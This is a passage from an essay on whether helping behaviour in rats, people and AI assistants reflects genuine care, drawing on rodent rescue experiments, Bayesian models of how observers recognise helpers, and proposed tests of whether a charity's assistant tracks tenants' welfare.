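*Does a rat free a trapped rat due to empathy* (2018) reports a more direct comparison, in which six rats chose between two compartments of a maze. They preferred releasing a trapped rat to entering an empty compartment, but they showed no preference between releasing a trapped rat and joining one whose tube was already open. Any extra preference for freeing the trapped rat was too small to detect in six animals. Carvalheiro and colleagues (2019) let rats leave the arena instead of helping, much as Batson's group had done with people. The rats then helped less often and more slowly, as one would expect if they wanted to end their own discomfort. They may also have simply disliked the bright arena.

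Other results count against the wish for company as the whole explanation. Charron, Talbot and colleagues (2024), in *In search of prosociality in rodents*, reviewed 80 studies of rodents that cooperate, share or help, and note that some researchers have tried to rule out this wish, for example by letting the trapped animal out into a separate compartment. Cox and Reichel did this in 2020, and Newen and colleagues cite their study as evidence that rats help whether or not they can meet afterwards, although the rats were more motivated when they could. Ruzal, Trachtenberg, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment since then in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*. A clear divider with holes kept the rats apart after every release. Five of eight rats learned to free a cagemate, four of eight learned to free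 a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, and none of eight learned to open an empty tube. Releasing the other rat also increased the distance between them.

In the original test, rats seldom helped strangers of another strain. That bias disappeared when the rats would not meet afterward, which suggests that it reflected whom rats want to meet more than whose distress affects them. Ruzal and colleagues then suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The rats became less sociable but kept helping. If a single wish for company caused both behaviors, both should have declined. This is the kind of evidence needed under Sober's analysis, and it came from intervening on one possible shared cause.

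It is still not evidence of care in particular. Ruzal and colleagues list relief of tension and the "warm glow" of helping as possible motives, alongside a wish to relieve another's distress. A rat that finds a struggling neighbour unpleasant would open the door and have no interest in following the other rat. In mice, what looks like rescue may be interest in the restraining device, according to *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice*.

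Newen and colleagues doubt that more studies of this kind will show rats to be either fully empathetic or not empathetic at all. They score species from 0 to 4 on several abilities. Rats get 3.2 for flexible behaviour, 2 for registering another animal's feelings, 1.2 for registering the other animal's situation and 0.4 for taking its point of view. Some of the low scores reflect a lack of studies. Still, a graded profile seems more accurate than a yes-or-no verdict, and it allows for the possibility of an agent that tracks some parts of others' welfare and misses the rest.

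### How people recognise a helper

People judge quickly whether one agent is helping another, and researchers have asked whether they do it with a single idea of helping or with many visual cues. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Tomer Ullman and colleagues showed adults short animations of a large and a small figure in a maze. The small figure wanted to reach a flower or a tree. The large one might have its own destination, or it might want to help or hinder the small one. Their model gives a social agent the reward

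ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − the cost of acting,

where ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The model assumes that each figure plans fairly well, and uses Bayes's rule to work backwards from its movements to its goal.

This is a simple version of the care hypothesis. The helper's objective includes another agent's objective, so the right action depends on that agent's goal. For example, pushing the small figure to the left helps it if its goal is the flower on the left, but hinders it if its goal is the tree on the right.

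Ullman and colleagues compared this model with one based on cues in the figures' movements, such as whether one was approaching the other or an object. The planning model matched people's judgments better. This supports the idea that observers understand helpers through a compact objective, which would explain why care seems so simple to describe. It doesn't show that helpers have such an objective, since a figure following a fixed script could have moved in the same way.

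Research on infants inspired the study. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies under a year old preferred a puppet that had pushed a climber up a hill to one that had pushed it down. They replaced the climber with a lifeless object to check that the babies didn't simply like upward pushing. But when 37 laboratories jointly repeated the experiment, about 49% of infants chose the helper, no different from chance. It is now much less certain that babies start life with a preference for helpers.

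### Learning a rule from a few examples

Most of these experiments test which hypothesis an observer should believe about an agent. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues instead ask which hypothesis a learner should adopt after seeing examples of right and wrong. Many moral rules forbid people to do something without requiring them to prevent it. Children learn such rules early, although few adults explain to them the difference between doing something and failing to prevent it.

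Suppose a trainee at the housing charity hears of five colleagues who got in trouble for giving out a tenant's address. The rule could be narrow, "don't give out addresses", or wide, "make sure that addresses don't get out". Suppose also that there are ten ways to break the narrow rule, and that the wide rule can be broken in those ways and in ten others, which all involve failing to stop someone else. If the five cases are a random sample of violations, each has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one. Together they favour the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to one. The trainee can therefore learn from the fact that no colleague got in trouble for failing to prevent a leak, even if both rules take equally long to write down.

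Nichols and colleagues taught adults unfamiliar rules in this way. Participants who saw only examples of people breaking a rule by their own acts tended to infer a rule about acts. When the examples included people who had left a bad outcome in place, participants inferred a rule that covered outcomes. The researchers also looked at records of how parents talk to young children, and nearly all the violations parents mentioned were things someone had done.

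This statistical penalty on flexible hypotheses often favours care over a family of rules, but here it favours a rule. Even a sensible learner that fully understands welfare could conclude from its examples that it must not mislead tenants, not that it should protect them from being misled. If the charity also showed its assistant correcting a landlord's false letter, the narrow rule would no longer fit the examples.

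### Adding a new cue

Parsimony contributed most to these disputes when it led to an experiment, and the thirst example suggests a general one. In this experiment, a rat drinks more after receiving a drug it has never had before. If a single state causes drinking, lever pressing and tolerance of quinine, the drug should increase all three. If each behavior has its own links to its causes, the effect on drinking would not predict an effect on the other two.

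The charity could do this with a fault code on heating meters. Suppose the assistant learns, only from messages about repairs, that code E7 means the heating will fail overnight. The charity then mentions the code in three messages about a debt, a lease and a complaint. Under the care hypothesis, the assistant should adjust each reply to protect the tenant from the cold, say with 95% probability. If it has no links for the new code, each of four possible replies is equally likely. Three correct adjustments would favour a shared state by 0.95³/0.25³, or about 55 to one.

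Penn and Povinelli would point out that the shared state might represent something other than welfare, such as how alarmed the tenant is likely to be. A test modelled on the children's blindfolds could check this. The charity could tell one copy of the assistant that E7 is serious and another that it is a harmless display error, then send both the same messages from tenants who are frightened by the code and want an engineer that night. An assistant that responded to alarm or sought approval would have reason to send the engineer in both cases. One that tracked the tenants' welfare would send him if told E7 was serious. If told it was harmless, it would explain the error and keep the engineer for someone whose heating was about to fail.
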